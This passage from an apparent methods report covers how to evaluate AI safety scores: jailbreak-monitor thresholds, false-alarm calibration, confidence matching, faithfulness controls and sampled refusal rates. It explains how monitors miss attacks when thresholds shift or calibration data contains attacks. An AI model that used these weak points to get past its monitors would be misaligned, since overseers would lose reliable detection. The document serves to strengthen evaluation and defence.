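With 100 harmless inputs and a false-alarm budget of 5%, k is 96, so the detector flags anything that scores above the 96th-lowest score. A new harmless input is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/101, just under 5%. The rule needs at least 19 harmless inputs for a 5% budget and 99 for a 1% budget. With fewer, k is larger than the number of harmless inputs, so the detector can't flag anything.

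The guarantee fails when future harmless inputs differ from the calibration inputs. Yun and colleagues set a threshold on clean images, applied it to altered but harmless ones, and then refitted it on other images with the same alteration:

| Harmless alteration | False alarms, clean threshold | False alarms, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
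| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |
| Noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |

Refitting the threshold brought every false-positive rate to between 4.5% and 5.4%, close to the 5% target. The detector did not change, so the threshold explains the whole improvement. However, the comparison covers only harmless images. To stop flagging most harmless pixelated images, the detector needs a much higher threshold, which may make it miss many pixelated attacks. The jailbreak monitors lost much of their coverage this way, so evaluators need to measure the detection rate again after refitting a threshold.

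Refitting also needs enough data. The 5% guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an evaluator might draw, so the false-alarm rate for any one set can be higher. In repeated draws of 100 images, the rate averaged 5.25% but exceeded 8.3% in about one draw in twenty. With 2,500 images, it rarely exceeded 5.8%.

A large sample doesn't help if it is too narrow. In a related test, Yun and colleagues compared thresholds set on 5,000 harmless images that all had the same kind of alteration with one set on a mixture of three kinds. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset, a threshold set only on cropped images flagged 26.6% of mirrored images and 22.3% of noisy ones. The threshold set on the mixture flagged between 4.3% and 5.6% of each of the three kinds. The cropped-only threshold also caught more attacks (96.1% against 88.4%), so a tester who looked only at attacks would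 choose the worse threshold.

Another difficulty is knowing which inputs are harmless. Suppose a company takes 10,000 user messages to be harmless, but 200 of them are attacks, and the monitor scores all 200 above everything else. With a 1% false-alarm budget, the threshold lets the monitor flag 100 messages, all of them attacks, and the other 100 attacks get through. The monitor misses half the attacks despite ranking the messages perfectly, because its calibration data contained attacks.

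### Comparing cases of equal confidence

An evaluator can hold confidence fixed by sorting the cases from both models into bands of similar confidence, comparing the scores within each band, and averaging the differences. Every band needs enough cases from both models, which Gani and colleagues point out may be impossible for reasoning models with a narrow range of confidence. If 1,000 answers fall into ten equally weighted bands and one band contains only three answers, each of those three contributes 3.3% of the total score, about 33 times as much as in a simple average.

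Comparing two models at equal confidence also works poorly when their confidence ranges barely overlap. If the old guard is rarely more than 80% sure and the new one is rarely less than 80% sure, they share only a band near 80%. That band contains the old guard's easiest messages and the new guard's hardest, so the evaluator is comparing the guards on different messages.

Matching on confidence removes a real effect when the improvement itself made the model more confident. Suppose a guard model classifies 100 messages about poisons. Its explanations average 0.40 in comprehensiveness when its confidence is 0.9, and 0.10 when its confidence is 0.6.

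| | Messages at 0.9 | Messages at 0.6 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 0.25 |
| After training | 80 | 20 | 0.34 |

The score within each band is the same before and after training, so the matched comparison shows no gain whether the guard learned to recognise more poisons or only became more confident. Telling which happened requires separate evidence, such as a count of the poisons the guard misses.

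Matching is safest when the evaluator knows what changed the model's confidence and that the cause is unrelated to the property being measured, as with a new sampling temperature or a reworded prompt. It is less safe after further training, which can change both the confidence and the property.

Matching can also preserve one finding while removing another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of an answer helps predict the model's behaviour, and grouped the explanations by the model's stated confidence (high, medium or low). The explanations helped in all three groups, so differences in confidence can't account for the whole benefit. But they helped more when confidence was higher, at least for the leading commercial models.

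Comparing two models within groups of similar stated confidence would remove any advantage one model gained from being confident more often. That would be a mistake if the model was more confident because it understood its own behaviour better. The researchers found that stated confidence did not predict whether answers were correct, so checking accuracy wouldn't show whether this was the reason.

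### Random and irrelevant disturbances

Random highlights and irrelevant reasoning steps serve as controls by showing how much effect any disturbance would have. This assumes that, apart from the content being tested, they disturb the model as much as the real test does.

Tehabsim and colleagues included such a control when they put SAA-like prompts into MTK's reference set: they also replaced the same 200 prompts with ordinary harmful ones. The table shows the share of attacks caught, averaged over three reference sets:

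| Chatbot and attacks | No replacement | Ordinary prompts | SAA-like prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, SAA | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Llama-2, SAA | 4.0% | 0% | 70.6% |
| Llama-2, other families | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Mistral, SAA | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% |
| Mistral, other families | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama-3, replacing prompts made no difference unless the new ones resembled SAA, so their content must have caused the gain. On Llama-2, detection of the other attack families fell by about 5 points with SAA-like prompts and by about as much with ordinary ones. Losing the original 200 prompts is therefore enough to explain the drop, without a tradeoff against SAA detection. On Mistral, however, most of the collapse in detection of the other families occurred only with the SAA-like prompts. Small differences in this table mean little because MTK's results vary a lot from one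 reference set to another.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) traces the use of random highlighting as a control to a 2017 paper by Samek and colleagues. This control fails when the input is redundant. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", deleting either word may change nothing, because the other is enough. A correct explanation that cites only "dull" would then do no better than a random one.

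*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) tries to disturb the text more gently by randomly removing some of the numbers that represent each word inside the model, rather than deleting whole words. To test comprehensiveness, it removes more numbers from the words that the explanation rates as important, and to test sufficiency, it keeps more of those words' numbers. The result is probably still unlike anything in the training data. An explanation that gives every word a high rating will also disturb the text more than one that singles out a few. A fair control would shuffle the same ratings among the words, so that the total disturbance stays about the same.

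A control can also hide part of a real result, as the shuffled reasoning steps may have done.

### Sampled answers

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by having the model answer several times and counting the results. For refusals, the score is the share of replies that refuse. For questions with a definite answer, the score is answer consistency, the share of replies that give the most common answer.

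Müller and colleagues compared answer consistency with three other measures of confidence on long answers to science and mathematics questions. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and grouped them by final answer. Consistency was well calibrated across models and datasets, but the model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to its own answer being true were not. The third measure multiplied the confidence values of all the tokens, so it fell towards zero for any long answer.

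Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted agreement among the answers to five versions of a prompt. For their larger models, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.582 for confidence from logits, but the difference was not statistically significant over six datasets. The two methods also scored different answers, because agreement always scores the majority answer. Majority answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for the answers chosen by logits.

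Müller and colleagues list three conditions that undermine consistency scores. A model may repeat the same mistake every time, a question may have several reasonable answers, or the grouping step may merge different answers or separate equivalent ones. The first is the most worrying for safety, because a chatbot that always recommends the same dangerous dose gets a perfect consistency score.

Measuring confidence by counting how often a model's samples agree doesn't remove the effect of temperature. If a model gives one of two answers 70% of the time at temperature 1, it will give that answer 84% of the time at temperature 0.5. Müller and colleagues kept the temperature fixed, so their results don't show that consistency stays calibrated at other temperatures.

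The main practical limit is the number of replies needed. If 20 replies to a harmful request contain no compliance, the true compliance rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies, again with no compliance. Consistency scores are noisy too. If a model gives a particular answer half the time, that answer will make up at most 30% or at least 70% of ten samples about a third of the time.

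### A minimum check for each score

The table lists the minimum an evaluator should do before attributing a score gain to the property the score is meant to measure. If a control could also remove a real improvement, the last column lists a second piece of evidence to collect.

| Score | Minimum check | The gain is spurious if |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness or sufficiency | Rescale the old model to the new one's average confidence, and score random highlights on both | The lead over random highlights is no larger than before, and a test that doesn't use the model's probabilities finds no improvement |
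| Effect of removing written reasoning | Compare questions with similar margins and accuracy before reasoning | Answers change equally often at equal margins, and the reasoning adds no more to the margin than before |
| Match between wording and confidence | Report the two separately | Only the average levels moved closer, and the wording follows confidence no better from one answer to the next |
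| Refusal likelihood | Sample replies to harmful and harmless requests at the product's settings | The model refuses no more harmful requests, or refuses more of everything |
| Accuracy under attack | Repeat the search at a wide range of temperatures and keep each model's worst result | The new model's worst result is no better than the old one's |
| Monitor detection rate | Refit both thresholds to the same false-alarm rate on the same real traffic | The new monitor no longer catches more attacks |
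| Probe accuracy | Compare AUROCs, including on unlikely truths and likely falsehoods | Accuracy rose but neither AUROC did |
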